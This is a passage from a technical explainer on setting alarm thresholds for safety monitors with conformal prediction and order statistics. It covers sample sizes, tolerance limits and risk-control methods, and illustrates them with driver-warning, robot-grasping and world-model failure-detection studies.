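| 19 | None (always alerts) | 0% | Highest score | 5% |
| 29 | Highest score | 3.3% | Highest score | 3.3% |
| 39 | Highest score | 2.5% | Second-highest score | 5% |
| 59 | Second-highest score | 3.3% | Third-highest score | 5% |
| 99 | Fourth-highest score | 4% | Fifth-highest score | 5% |

The table assumes a 5% target and no tied scores. The rules differ only when $(M+1)\varepsilon^*$ is a whole number. In those cases, the published algorithm's exact miss rate equals its setting $\varepsilon$, with no rounding error, so subtracting the discretization error is unnecessary and shifts the threshold by one rank. With 29 examples, $(M+1)\varepsilon^*$ is 1.5, and the subtraction only cancels the rounding.

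Both rules are shorter to state with the p-value. Without ties, $p$ equals $1 + 1/(M+1) - q$, so the published algorithm alerts when $p \ge \varepsilon^*$ and the order-statistic rule alerts when $p > \varepsilon^*$. In the flight-testing paper, Feldman and colleagues define the threshold by the order-statistic formula, but they also say this is equivalent to alerting when the p-value is at least the target. The equivalence fails when the p-value equals the target, but this doesn't matter for a 5% or 10% target in their experiments, because neither is a multiple of 1/51.

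The order-statistic rule is the better default because it meets the same target with fewer false alarms. In the example, the published algorithm would raise an alarm for every safe drive with a forecast clearance above 6.8 metres and up to 8.3 metres, and the guarantee doesn't require those alarms. The difference shrinks with more examples, because a shift of one rank among 1,000 hardly changes the threshold. A team using either rule should compute the rank in whole numbers or exact fractions, because floating-point rounding can turn an exact equality into a tiny inequality and shift the threshold by one rank.

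Ties are another reason to prefer the fixed threshold. If a new forecast is exactly 8.3 metres, the published algorithm randomly draws $U$ from 0 and 1 and alerts only if it draws 0. Two identical situations can therefore get different responses, and anyone investigating a missed alert would need a record of the draw. The advantage of drawing at random is that the miss rate doesn't depend on how often scores tie. The order-statistic rule alerts on ties and always gives the same response to the same score. This can make the miss rate lower than the formula implies, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the reduction is no larger than the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

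With coarse scores, it matters that the alert sounds at the threshold as well as below it. Suppose a model grades situations from 1 to 5, and the highest grade among 39 unsafe calibration examples is a 3, which six of them received, so the threshold is 3. An alert coded to sound "below 3" instead of "at or below 3" would miss all six, or 15% of the calibration examples.

### What happens with too few unsafe examples

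With fewer than 19 unsafe examples, neither rule can meet a 5% target except by always alerting. Luo and colleagues prove that this is mostly not the fault of their algorithm. Any rule that uses only the rank of the new score among $M$ unsafe scores, and that keeps the miss rate at or below $\varepsilon^*$ for every distribution of scores, has

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \ge 1 - (M+1)\,\varepsilon^*.$$

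For a 5% target, the limit is 75% with four unsafe examples, 50% with nine, and 5% with 18. With 19, the limit falls to zero and no longer constrains the rule.

The proof covers rules that alert regardless of the score with probability $1-\gamma$ and, with probability $\gamma$, alert or not depending on the number of unsafe scores above the new one. If a rule alerts for every value of that number, its false-alarm rate is 100%. Otherwise, there is at least one value for which it does not alert. An unsafe situation produces that value with probability $1/(M+1)$, so the miss rate is at least $\gamma/(M+1)$. To meet the target, $\gamma$ can be at most $(M+1)\varepsilon^*$. The rule then alerts regardless of the score in at least $1-(M+1)\varepsilon^*$ of all situations, including safe ones.

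This limit can be reached in principle. With nine unsafe examples, a system could toss a fair coin in each situation, alerting on heads and using the highest unsafe score as its threshold on tails. Using the threshold only half the time halves the 10% miss rate to 5%, which meets the target. If the score separates safe and unsafe situations perfectly, the false-alarm rate is exactly 50%, which few drivers would tolerate.

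Luo and colleagues only conjecture that the limit applies to all rules, including those that use the values of the scores and not just their order. A short argument supports the conjecture if the miss guarantee has to hold for every exchangeable distribution. Any ten numbers in random order form an exchangeable sequence, with the first nine as calibration scores and the last as the new unsafe score. The probability of silence, averaged over which number comes last, must therefore be at most $\varepsilon^*$. Since each number is equally likely to come last, the probability of silence given any particular number in last place is at most $10\varepsilon^*$. When a safe situation arrives after nine unsafe examples, its score and theirs are also ten numbers, so the system stays silent with probability at most $10\varepsilon^*$, and the false-alarm rate is at least $1-10\varepsilon^*$.

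To do better, a designer has to assume something about the distribution of scores. The nine forecast clearances in the earlier example ran from 0.4 to 4.8 metres. With so few examples, a ranking rule can keep the miss rate to 5% only by alerting at any distance or at random. If such scores follow a bell curve, the textbook formula for predicting one further value gives a 5% threshold of about 4.9 metres. But that 5% depends on the bell curve being right in its upper tail, where nine examples offer almost no evidence. If large forecast errors are more common than the curve implies, the miss rate is higher than 5%.

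Luo and colleagues call their algorithm asymptotically optimal because of this limit. The claim is about how many examples a given target requires. Halving the miss rate takes about twice as many unsafe examples, and no ranking rule can avoid this without many more false alarms. The algorithm doesn't always have the lowest possible false-alarm rate for a given target, because the order-statistic rule is sometimes one rank better.

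### Why the number of safe examples doesn't matter

Neither rule uses safe examples, so the threshold in the worked example is 6.8 metres whether the log also contains 100 safe drives or 100,000. The miss limit is conditional on the situation being unsafe, so it still holds if the base rate of unsafe situations changes.

Luo and colleagues checked this on driving data by deleting safe examples from the calibration set, which raised the proportion of unsafe ones, and found no qualitative change in performance. A team can therefore search for unsafe situations instead of waiting for them to occur at their natural rate. For the flight-testing monitor, Feldman and colleagues ran simulations until they had 50 unsafe flights and kept however many safe ones occurred along the way. Safe examples are still useful because the false-alarm rate can't be estimated from unsafe ones.

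A threshold calibrated on all classes together doesn't have this protection. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) uses animal photographs to show the problem. The calibration set had 2,000 images (10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs), while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, methods that ranked each image against its own class met their target for including the true labels, but methods that ranked against all the images together could fall far short of it.

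The drawback is more inconclusive cases, as with the separate corrections of Cairoli and colleagues. Such cases are likely when the classes are hard to tell apart, according to *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021).

The guarantee still holds if unsafe situations become more or less common, but it can fail if the kinds of unsafe situation or their proportions change. Suppose half of the unsafe situations on the road are cars cutting in, which the system misses 9% of the time, and half are cars braking suddenly, which it misses 1% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5%. If cars cutting in rise to 80% of unsafe situations, the overall miss rate rises to 7.4%, even if unsafe situations are no more common than before. Data collection can cause the same problem. If a team stages its unsafe examples on a test track and includes too many cases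 of sudden braking because they are easier to stage, its list will contain too many low scores and the threshold will be too low for the road.

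## How many unsafe examples are enough

A team that sets its threshold at the highest of 19 unsafe scores meets a 5% miss target only on average over calibration sets. The threshold it deploys could have a miss rate of 1% or 12%, and the team can't tell which from those 19 examples. But it can calculate how likely each miss rate is, and use that to decide whether 19 examples are enough or whether to wait for 59 or 300.

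### The miss rate of one threshold

Pick a miss rate $r$, say 5%, and let $t_r$ be the surrogate score that exactly 5% of all unsafe situations exceed. Nobody knows where $t_r$ lies, but if the calibration scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, each has a 5% chance of lying above it. Now suppose the threshold is the $j$-th highest of $M$ unsafe scores. It misses more than 5% of unsafe situations exactly when it lies below $t_r$, which happens when fewer than $j$ calibration scores lie above $t_r$. The number above $t_r$ behaves like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. For any $r$, therefore,

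$$\Pr(\text{miss rate} > r) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{M}{i} r^i (1-r)^{M-i}.$$

If the threshold is the highest score, $j$ is 1 and only the term $(1-r)^M$ remains. This is the chance that all $M$ calibration scores fall below $t_r$. For a 5% miss rate, the chance is 38% with 19 examples ($0.95^{19}$), 23% with 29, and just under 5% with 59.

Statisticians write the same law as a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, so that $k = M+1-j$, the miss rate follows

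$$\text{Beta}(M+1-k,\; k), \qquad \text{with mean } \mu = \frac{M+1-k}{M+1} \text{ and standard deviation } \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{M+2}}.$$

The mean of the Beta distribution equals the miss rate from the rank argument. Vovk shows that the Beta distribution and the binomial sum are equivalent, and traces the distribution to statistical work from the 1940s.

| Unsafe examples | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Miss rate that one calibration set in 20 exceeds |
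|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 29 | Highest score | 3.3% | 23% | 9.8% |
| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 59 | Third-highest score | 5% | 43% | 10.3% |
| 99 | Fifth-highest score | 5% | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th-highest score | 5% | 48% | 6.2% |

With 59 examples and a 5% target, the order-statistic rule sets the threshold at the third-highest score, because that makes the average miss rate exactly 5%. But there is then a 43% chance that the actual miss rate exceeds 5%. So 59 examples provide a high-probability guarantee only if the team raises the threshold to the highest score.

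Collecting more examples and applying the same rule raises the chance that the miss rate exceeds the 5% target. That chance approaches one half, because the rule keeps the average miss rate at 5% while the distribution around it becomes more symmetrical. However, the excess gets smaller. In the worst 5% of calibration sets, the miss rate is above 14.6% with 19 examples and above 6.2% with 999.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with about half of the cases from the class they wanted to protect. For each data set, they chose a threshold whose observed error on that class was at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

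Real data vary in the same way. In Vovk's class-by-class experiment, the rate for spam averaged 5.15% but ranged from 2.86% to 7.92% across individual runs. Part of that range is noise from the limited number of test messages.

### Fifty-nine examples and tolerance limits

Suppose a team uses the highest unsafe score as its threshold and accepts a chance $\delta$ that the true miss rate exceeds the target $\varepsilon^*$. It needs

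$$(1-\varepsilon^*)^M \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon^*)}.$$

A 5% target miss rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 unsafe examples. With the threshold set at the highest score among the examples, the chance of exceeding the target is 5.1% with 58 examples and 4.8% with 59. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if this threshold doesn't meet the confidence level, no other example's score will, because a lower threshold misses more unsafe situations.

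Nuclear engineers use the same number when they run a simulation code 59 times and take the highest result, which is above the 95th percentile of possible results with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this value a tolerance limit. The method goes back to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks on sample sizes. Porter writes in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* that the industry likes the method because it is simple and fits existing regulation.

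The theory of tolerance limits also includes both kinds of guarantee. In a National Bureau of Standards report, Proschan distinguishes intervals that contain a given proportion of a population on average (a marginal guarantee) from intervals that contain at least that proportion in a stated share of samples (a high-probability guarantee). Vovk shows that conformal methods with a separate calibration set provide both, though the guaranteed levels differ. Newer papers call the high-probability guarantee training-conditional, calibration-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct"). *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes it as an increasingly popular subject.

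The stronger guarantee makes the threshold more cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that the limit from 59 runs tends to lie substantially above the 95th percentile. For an alarm rule, this means more false alarms. A threshold set at the highest of 59 unsafe scores misses 1.7% of unsafe situations on average, well below the 5% target. More examples reduce this excess caution. At 95% confidence, a team can use the second-highest score with 93 examples, the third-highest with 124, and the fifth-highest with 181. The average miss rate for the fifth-highest is 2.7%.

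Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise the method because repeating the search may well produce a higher limit. A second batch of 59 does have an even chance of containing the highest of all 118 values, but this doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns only whether the limit covers 95% of cases. A team does lose the guarantee if it calibrates twice and keeps the lower threshold, because its chance of missing more than 5% of cases rises from 4.8% to 9.5%. It should instead pool the two batches and use the second-highest of the 118 scores.

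Tong and colleagues turned the calculation into an algorithm for any classifier that produces a score. It holds out half of the examples from the protected class, computes the binomial sum for each possible rank, and picks the lowest threshold for which the sum is at most $\delta$. They applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations of which only 60 preceded a killing. Holding out half of the 60 leaves 30 examples, and with 30 examples the lowest miss limit that any threshold can support at 90% confidence is 7.4%. They suggested that a limit of 20% might be reasonable for political scientists who want a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. (Anyone who looks up the minimum sample sizes in their paper should know that two are swapped. A 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 examples, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45.)

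These counts exclude any examples used to train the score. Feldman and colleagues use the same unsafe examples to build and calibrate their detector, so they don't have to hold any out, which helps when there are only about 25. Their guarantee on the average miss rate still holds, but the Beta law is for a separate calibration set and may not hold here. Vovk left open whether methods that reuse data have a comparable high-probability guarantee. Ten years later, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) took up the question and found no earlier finite-sample results on it.

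### Does high confidence take hundreds of examples?

Luo and colleagues argue that a high-probability guarantee takes far more data than a conformal one. By their account, the number of unsafe examples grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the first and like $1/\varepsilon$ for the second. Their derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed average can be from the true one. For a fixed threshold, it gives, with probability $1-\delta$,

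$$\text{true miss rate} \le \text{observed miss rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

Even if the threshold misses none of the $M$ examples, the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ only when

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a 5% target and 95% confidence, this comes to 600 examples.

The order-statistic argument gives the same guarantee with 59 examples. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every miss rate, including rates near 50%, where the observed rate varies most from sample to sample, so it does not account for the much smaller variation near zero. Luo and colleagues describe the bound as the tightest possible up to constants, which is true in the middle of the range but not for the low rates that a warning system targets. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $\varepsilon$, so the exact requirement is about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$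 and grows like $1/\varepsilon$, as the conformal requirement does. At a 1% target, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 examples and the exact calculation requires 299.

With order statistics, finding a good threshold takes no more examples than checking a fixed one, because the team decides which rank to use before it sees the scores.

Vovk had already called the Hoeffding version "somewhat crude" and also given the exact binomial version. If a team calibrates on 999 examples with a 5% target error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 8.9% on the true error rate, at 95% confidence. Another inequality that Vovk mentions, which is tighter for small targets, gives 7.3%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 6.2%.

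The conformal rule still needs fewer examples, but only by a factor of about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 2.3 at 90%. It needs $1/\varepsilon^* - 1$ examples, compared with roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^*$ for a limit that holds with confidence $1-\delta$. A team that has 25 unsafe examples and can't get more can therefore guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5%, but not a 5% limit at 95% confidence. With 59 examples, the conformal rule also lets a team set the threshold at the third-highest score instead of the highest, which gives fewer false alarms.

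The conformal rule requires only that scores be exchangeable, while the Beta law requires them to be independent. This difference arises even in ordinary experiments. Vovk notes that shuffling a fixed data set makes its cases exchangeable but not necessarily independent.

Luo and colleagues list one more advantage of the conformal guarantee, that it always holds, while the other guarantee holds only with probability $1-\delta$. But the conformal guarantee covers the average miss rate over all calibration sets, including those that turn out badly, while the other covers the miss rate of the threshold actually chosen. A threshold at the highest of 59 scores satisfies both, with an average miss rate of 1.7% and 95% confidence that the actual miss rate is at most 5%.

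### Every user of a threshold shares its error

Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a warning system on 19 unsafe examples and installs the resulting threshold in 100,000 cars. There is a 13.5% chance that the threshold misses more than 10% of unsafe situations. If so, the whole fleet has this problem, because every car's threshold comes from the same calibration set.

If 1,000 of these cars each meet one unsafe situation in a year, the expected number of misses is 50. If each car had its own threshold, set from its own 19 examples, the total would usually be within about 14 of 50. With one shared threshold, the standard deviation is 48 misses, and one manufacturer in 20 would have a threshold that misses, on average, 146 or more of the 1,000 situations.

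This risk differs from the clustered misses that worry Luo and colleagues, because a shared threshold links the failures of different cars even when their situations are unrelated. For a driver who knows nothing more about the calibration set, the chance of a missed warning in an unsafe situation is 5% under either arrangement. But a regulator or manufacturer is responsible for the total number of missed warnings, and so has a reason to ask for the high-probability guarantee.

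To check for correlated failures, the researchers split the Lyft driving data at random 100 times, with about 50 unsafe calibration examples in each split, and measured the variance of the miss rate. At a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014. Because variance is in squared units, this is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a run that misses 10% of unsafe situations would not be unusual. The researchers nevertheless describe the variances as very low and conclude that the miss rates cluster around the target.

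| Target | Reported variance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 points | 5.9 points |

The calculation in the last column assumes 50 unsafe examples for calibration, 50 for testing, and an average miss rate equal to the target. The test count is a guess based on the calibration and test splits being the same size. About half the expected variance comes from the Beta law and half from the small number of test examples, so the thresholds' true miss rates probably varied less than the reported figures.

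The experiment could hardly have detected correlated failures, and there was no sign of them in the reported variation, which is close to what chance predicts. Random shuffling makes the cases exchangeable even if they were linked on the road, so the variation depends on little except the number of unsafe cases in each split. Taking one trajectory from each scene also removed the most obvious source of clustering. A test for clustered misses would have to keep each journey together and compare the number of misses between journeys.

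### Three ways to compute the threshold

The counts so far apply when every unsafe case is either caught or missed. A designer may instead want a graded loss, for example 0 for a timely alert, 0.5 for a late one and 1 for none, or may want to limit several rates together. Three general methods can handle these requirements. The first two reduce to order-statistic rules when the loss only records whether an unsafe case was missed.

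*Conformal risk control* limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the $M$ unsafe examples when the threshold is $\lambda$, with losses between 0 and 1 that never increase as the threshold rises. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give the formula for false alarms. For misses, where a lower threshold is riskier, it becomes

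$$\hat\lambda_{\text{CRC}} = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{M}{M+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{M+1} \le \varepsilon^*\right\}.$$

The term $1/(M+1)$ allows for the new case having the worst possible loss. With 39 examples and a 5% target, the losses on the calibration set can total at most 1, which permits one miss or two late alerts. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for any alert, the formula gives the same threshold as the order-statistic rule.

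*Upper-confidence-bound calibration*, which Schirmer and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Bates and colleagues, limits the loss of the deployed threshold for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. It replaces the corrected average with an upper confidence bound $U(\lambda)$ on the true loss:

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{UCB}} = \min\{\lambda : U(\lambda) \le \varepsilon^*\}.$$

For plain misses, the exact bound is the largest miss rate that would still produce so few misses with probability at least $\delta$. If $m(\lambda)$ is the number of misses on the calibration set, then

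$$U(\lambda) = \max\left\{r : \Pr\big(\text{Bin}(M,r) \le m(\lambda)\big) \ge \delta\right\},$$

where $\text{Bin}(M,r)$ is the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. With no misses, the bound is $1-\delta^{1/M}$, which first drops below 5% at 59 examples when $\delta$ is 5%. The resulting threshold is the one that the algorithm of Tong and colleagues would choose. For graded losses a designer needs a more general bound, and Schirmer and colleagues use one known as Hoeffding-Bentkus.

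This method doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds it tries, because the true loss only grows as the threshold falls. We can picture the search as starting at a threshold where every situation sets off an alert, then lowering it as long as the bound stays within the limit. The search can end at a bad threshold only if it passes the point where the true loss first exceeds the limit, and the bound at that one point is wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

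*Learn then Test* drops the requirement that the loss move in one direction, which is why it can limit both error rates in the robot monitor. In symbols, let $m(\lambda)$ be the misses among $M$ unsafe examples and $f(\lambda)$ the false alarms among $S$ safe ones, with limits $\varepsilon^*$ and $\alpha$. For each of $L$ candidate thresholds, compute

$$p(\lambda) = \max\Big\{\Pr\big(\text{Bin}(M,\varepsilon^*) \le m(\lambda)\big),\; \Pr\big(\text{Bin}(S,\alpha) \le f(\lambda)\big)\Big\}$$

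and keep the set $\hat\Lambda = \{\lambda : p(\lambda) \le \delta/L\}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold in $\hat\Lambda$ meets both limits. Because the guarantee covers the whole set, the designer can choose freely within it, and Podolinsky and colleagues take the threshold that catches the most failures early.

With $L = 100$ candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, dividing $\delta$ by $L$ raises the minimum for a 5% miss limit from 59 unsafe examples to 149. A designer who fixes the order of the candidates in advance can instead test each at the full 5% and stop at the first failure, which lowers the minimum back to 59.

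The confidence bound suits cases where many people will depend on one threshold for a long time, or where an auditor has to approve a particular version. Schirmer and colleagues suggest it when there are enough examples and a single violation would be serious. The seriousness of a violation is a weaker reason to choose it, because both the confidence bound and conformal risk control permit some misses. In their experiments on language models, the confidence bound caught fewer errors than conformal risk control, as its extra caution would imply. Conformal risk control suits a team with too few examples for a useful confidence bound. It also suits an operator with many sites that each calibrate on their own data, because the errors average out across sites. Learn then Test is worth its drawbacks when two limits pull the threshold in opposite directions or when the loss can both rise and fall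 as the threshold changes.

### Counts for common targets

With the minimum number of unsafe examples for any target, the threshold is the highest unsafe score, so a single odd example can push it so high that most safe situations set off an alert. Luo and colleagues got good results with about $1.5/\varepsilon^* - 1$ unsafe examples, or 29 for a 5% target. That is still too few for the order-statistic rule to drop the highest score, which takes 39 examples, or 93 at 95% confidence.

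The counts assume independent examples, so ten clips of the same near miss add little more information than one. If one in 10,000 cases is unsafe, collecting 59 unsafe examples takes about 590,000 logged cases, and collecting 299 takes about three million.

| Target miss rate | Average over calibration sets | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 95% confidence, threshold at the second-highest score | 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality |
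|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 46 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 473 | About 15,000 |

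## Choosing or learning the safety score

The miss limit holds for any surrogate score, even a random number, as long as the team fixes the score before calibrating the alert threshold. But the choice of score largely determines the false-alarm rate.

The alerts depend only on the order of the scores. If a team doubles every score or takes its logarithm, the threshold changes but the alerts stay the same. A network's predicted probability of success can therefore be far too high and still make a good score, as long as it is higher for safe situations than for unsafe ones.

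### How much separation an alarm needs

Suppose safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and there are enough unsafe examples for the threshold to meet its limit almost exactly. The false-alarm rate then depends only on the distance between the two averages.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Chance that a random safe case scores above a random unsafe one | False alarms at a 5% miss rate | False alarms at a 10% miss rate |
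|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 61% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The second column gives the area under the ROC curve, which researchers often report. Even with an area of 92%, an alarm with a 5% miss limit would go off in more than a third of safe situations, because the threshold depends on the few unsafe situations that look safest, while the area averages over all unsafe situations. A team should compare scores by their false-alarm rates at the miss limit it plans to use.

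In theory, the best score is how common an observation is among safe situations divided by how common it is among unsafe ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score gives fewer false alarms at the same miss rate. Nobody knows this ratio for a real road or robot, so every practical score is an attempt to approximate it.

It is easy to break the condition that the score be fixed before calibration. Suppose a team has 19 unsafe examples and sets its threshold at the highest score among them, which gives an average miss rate of 5%. The team then tries ten candidate scores on the same 19 examples and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms. If all ten scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lowest of the ten thresholds averages 0.86, so the average miss rate rises to 14%. The team could avoid this by choosing the score on a separate set of unsafe examples. It could also calibrate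 each of the ten scores to a miss rate of 0.5%, which would take 199 unsafe examples. The ten miss rates would then add up to 5%, so the chosen score's average miss rate could be no higher than that. Retraining a predictor also creates a new score, which needs a new threshold.

### Forecasts from a simulator

Luo and colleagues tested their rule on the nuScenes and Lyft driving datasets in experiments from 2021 to 2023. As in the driver-warning example, they used the distance to the nearest road user as the surrogate score, which they computed from the Trajectron++ forecast.

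A car straight ahead is more dangerous than one equally far to the side, so they weighted distance by direction, using a Mahalanobis distance. It scales distance along the direction of travel by the driver's speed, and distance to the side by one metre, about half a car's width. If these are the units of length, then for a driver going 10 metres per second, a car 20 metres ahead is 2 units away and a car 20 metres to the side is 20 units away. The forward distance is then the number of seconds the driver would take to cover it.

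In the nuScenes tests, averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound for every target, and the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. When Luo and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe examples and loosened the target in proportion, the false-alarm rate stayed low and fairly flat.

The false-alarm rate below 1% is good evidence that the forecasts rank scenes correctly by clearance, but it doesn't tell us much about a road where danger is rare. The nuScenes validation split has only 105 scenes, so the 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples made up about half of them or more. Most of these tests also used a very loose safety limit of 25 units. Each split had 150 test scenes, of which perhaps 50 to 80 were safe, so a rate below 1% means less than one false alarm per split.

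The Lyft data come closer to that. The limit was 3.5 units, and about 50 of roughly 2,400 calibration scenes (2%) were unsafe. Luo and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively similar. They didn't compare the forecast with a simpler score, such as the current distance to the nearest car, so it is unclear how much the forecasting contributed. They expect a predictor trained on an industrial dataset to separate safe from unsafe scenes better than theirs, which was trained on a small academic one.

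### Scores from a trained network

Their second application, the robot arm that picks up objects, has no physical simulator. The surrogate score is the success probability predicted by GQ-CNN, a published neural network that takes a three-dimensional scan of the object and a proposed grip. Luo and colleagues used pick attempts on synthetic objects that were not used to train the network, with half for calibration and half for testing, again across 100 random splits.

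At a 5% target, the alarm missed 5% of failures and sounded for 11% of successful picks. At a 10% target, it missed 10% and sounded for 4%. These figures are close to those in the table above for averages three standard deviations apart. Doubling the permitted misses cut false alarms by nearly two thirds because the network gave a few failing grips very high probabilities of success. A threshold high enough to catch those grips also sets off the alarm for many good ones.

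Luo and colleagues then deliberately made the score worse by mixing the network's probability with random numbers. They gave the random numbers a quarter of the total weight, then half, then all of it. The miss rate stayed within the bound each time, but the false-alarm rate rose as the noise increased. With random numbers alone, the false-alarm rate fell from 95% at the 5% target to 90% at the 10% target, the same rates as in the first row of the table.

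This experiment supports the proof, but it also shows why monitoring only misses is risky. If a software fault replaced the score with noise before calibration, the miss rate would look normal, and the fault would show up only in the alerts on safe situations.

### World models and what they fail to perceive

Trajectron++ forecasts positions, which are enough to tell whether two cars will come too close. Listing the quantities that matter is much harder for a robot that handles food or cables. Some teams therefore use a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's sensors will register after a given action. It usually compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. A classifier can then turn the predicted states into a probability of failure.

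Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied dangers that sensors don't reveal. In one experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. One world model used only camera images, and another also used readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The researchers let the robot spill the rice 50 times and recorded the spill probability each model predicted for the movement that caused the spill. The camera-only model predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the spills, while the model with touch did so only once.

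Kim and colleagues used these 50 spills as a calibration set, with a target miss rate of 12%. If the safety score is one minus the predicted spill probability, the threshold is the sixth-highest score among the spills, since $\lfloor 51 \times 0.12 \rfloor = 6$. The threshold was 0.98 for the camera-only model and 0.76 for the model with touch. They then ran each robot 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one, stopping the pour whenever the alarm sounded.

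| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spill probability that stops the pour | 2% | 24% |
| Filled bottle: share of runs with a spill | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: share of runs stopped needlessly | 82% | 40% |

The spill rate of 14% (seven of 50 runs) is consistent with the target. The models differ in their false alarms. At this target, a random score would stop 88% of the empty-bottle runs, which is within the camera-only model's 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%. Calibration made the camera-only robot about as safe as the other by stopping nearly every pour, because the images don't show whether there is rice in the bottle.

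This was hard to predict from ordinary accuracy figures. On held-out recordings, the two models predicted future spills about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.988 for the camera-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch. Most moments are easy to classify, and the hard ones barely affect the overall score. Where the two models disagreed, the camera-only model's F1 score was zero.

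Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*, because the camera shows a spill once it has happened but not that one is coming. They contrast it with an *estimation gap*, in which the sensors can't show whether the situation is already unsafe. In their example, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax below 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, but an ordinary camera shows only that some of the wax has melted.

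To measure such a gap before building an alarm, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the label (safe or unsafe), $X$ is the observation, and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it determines the label completely. They estimate a lower bound on the ratio by training a simple classifier on the model's encoding of the image. For the wax, the ratio was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with the infrared one. The classifier's accuracy was 87% with the ordinary camera and 97% with the infrared one, which made the ordinary camera look much better than it was because most of the examples were safe. For the rice, the ordinary camera scored 0.96 because it shows spills that have already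 happened. A high ratio for the present therefore doesn't rule out a prediction gap.

Training can partly make up for a missing sensor. A robot trained and run with only the ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Kim and colleagues trained another model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and a robot using that model lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. However, it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The extra training had taught the robot that lifting the pan helps, but the images still didn't show how hot the wax was.

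In a simulated version of the task, a hidden danger also misled the training. A vehicle overheated inside a hot zone, but camera images showed the damage only after it had left. The control policy trained on those images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, where it continued to overheat without the images showing it. Labels for an alarm should therefore come from a measurement of the true outcome. If a team labelled its calibration examples using the same camera that supplies the score, its measured miss rate would leave out every failure the camera can't show.

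### Scores that measure how unusual a run is

A world model can also supply a score without examples of failures. It is trained only on normal runs, and anything it predicts badly is treated as suspect. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used two such scores for two-armed robots: the model's uncertainty about its next prediction, and the difference between the prediction and the sensor readings that followed. They compared these with other scores under the same calibration procedure, including how badly a compression network reproduces the current image, how far the image lies from the nearest normal one, and how jerky the movement is. The world model detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

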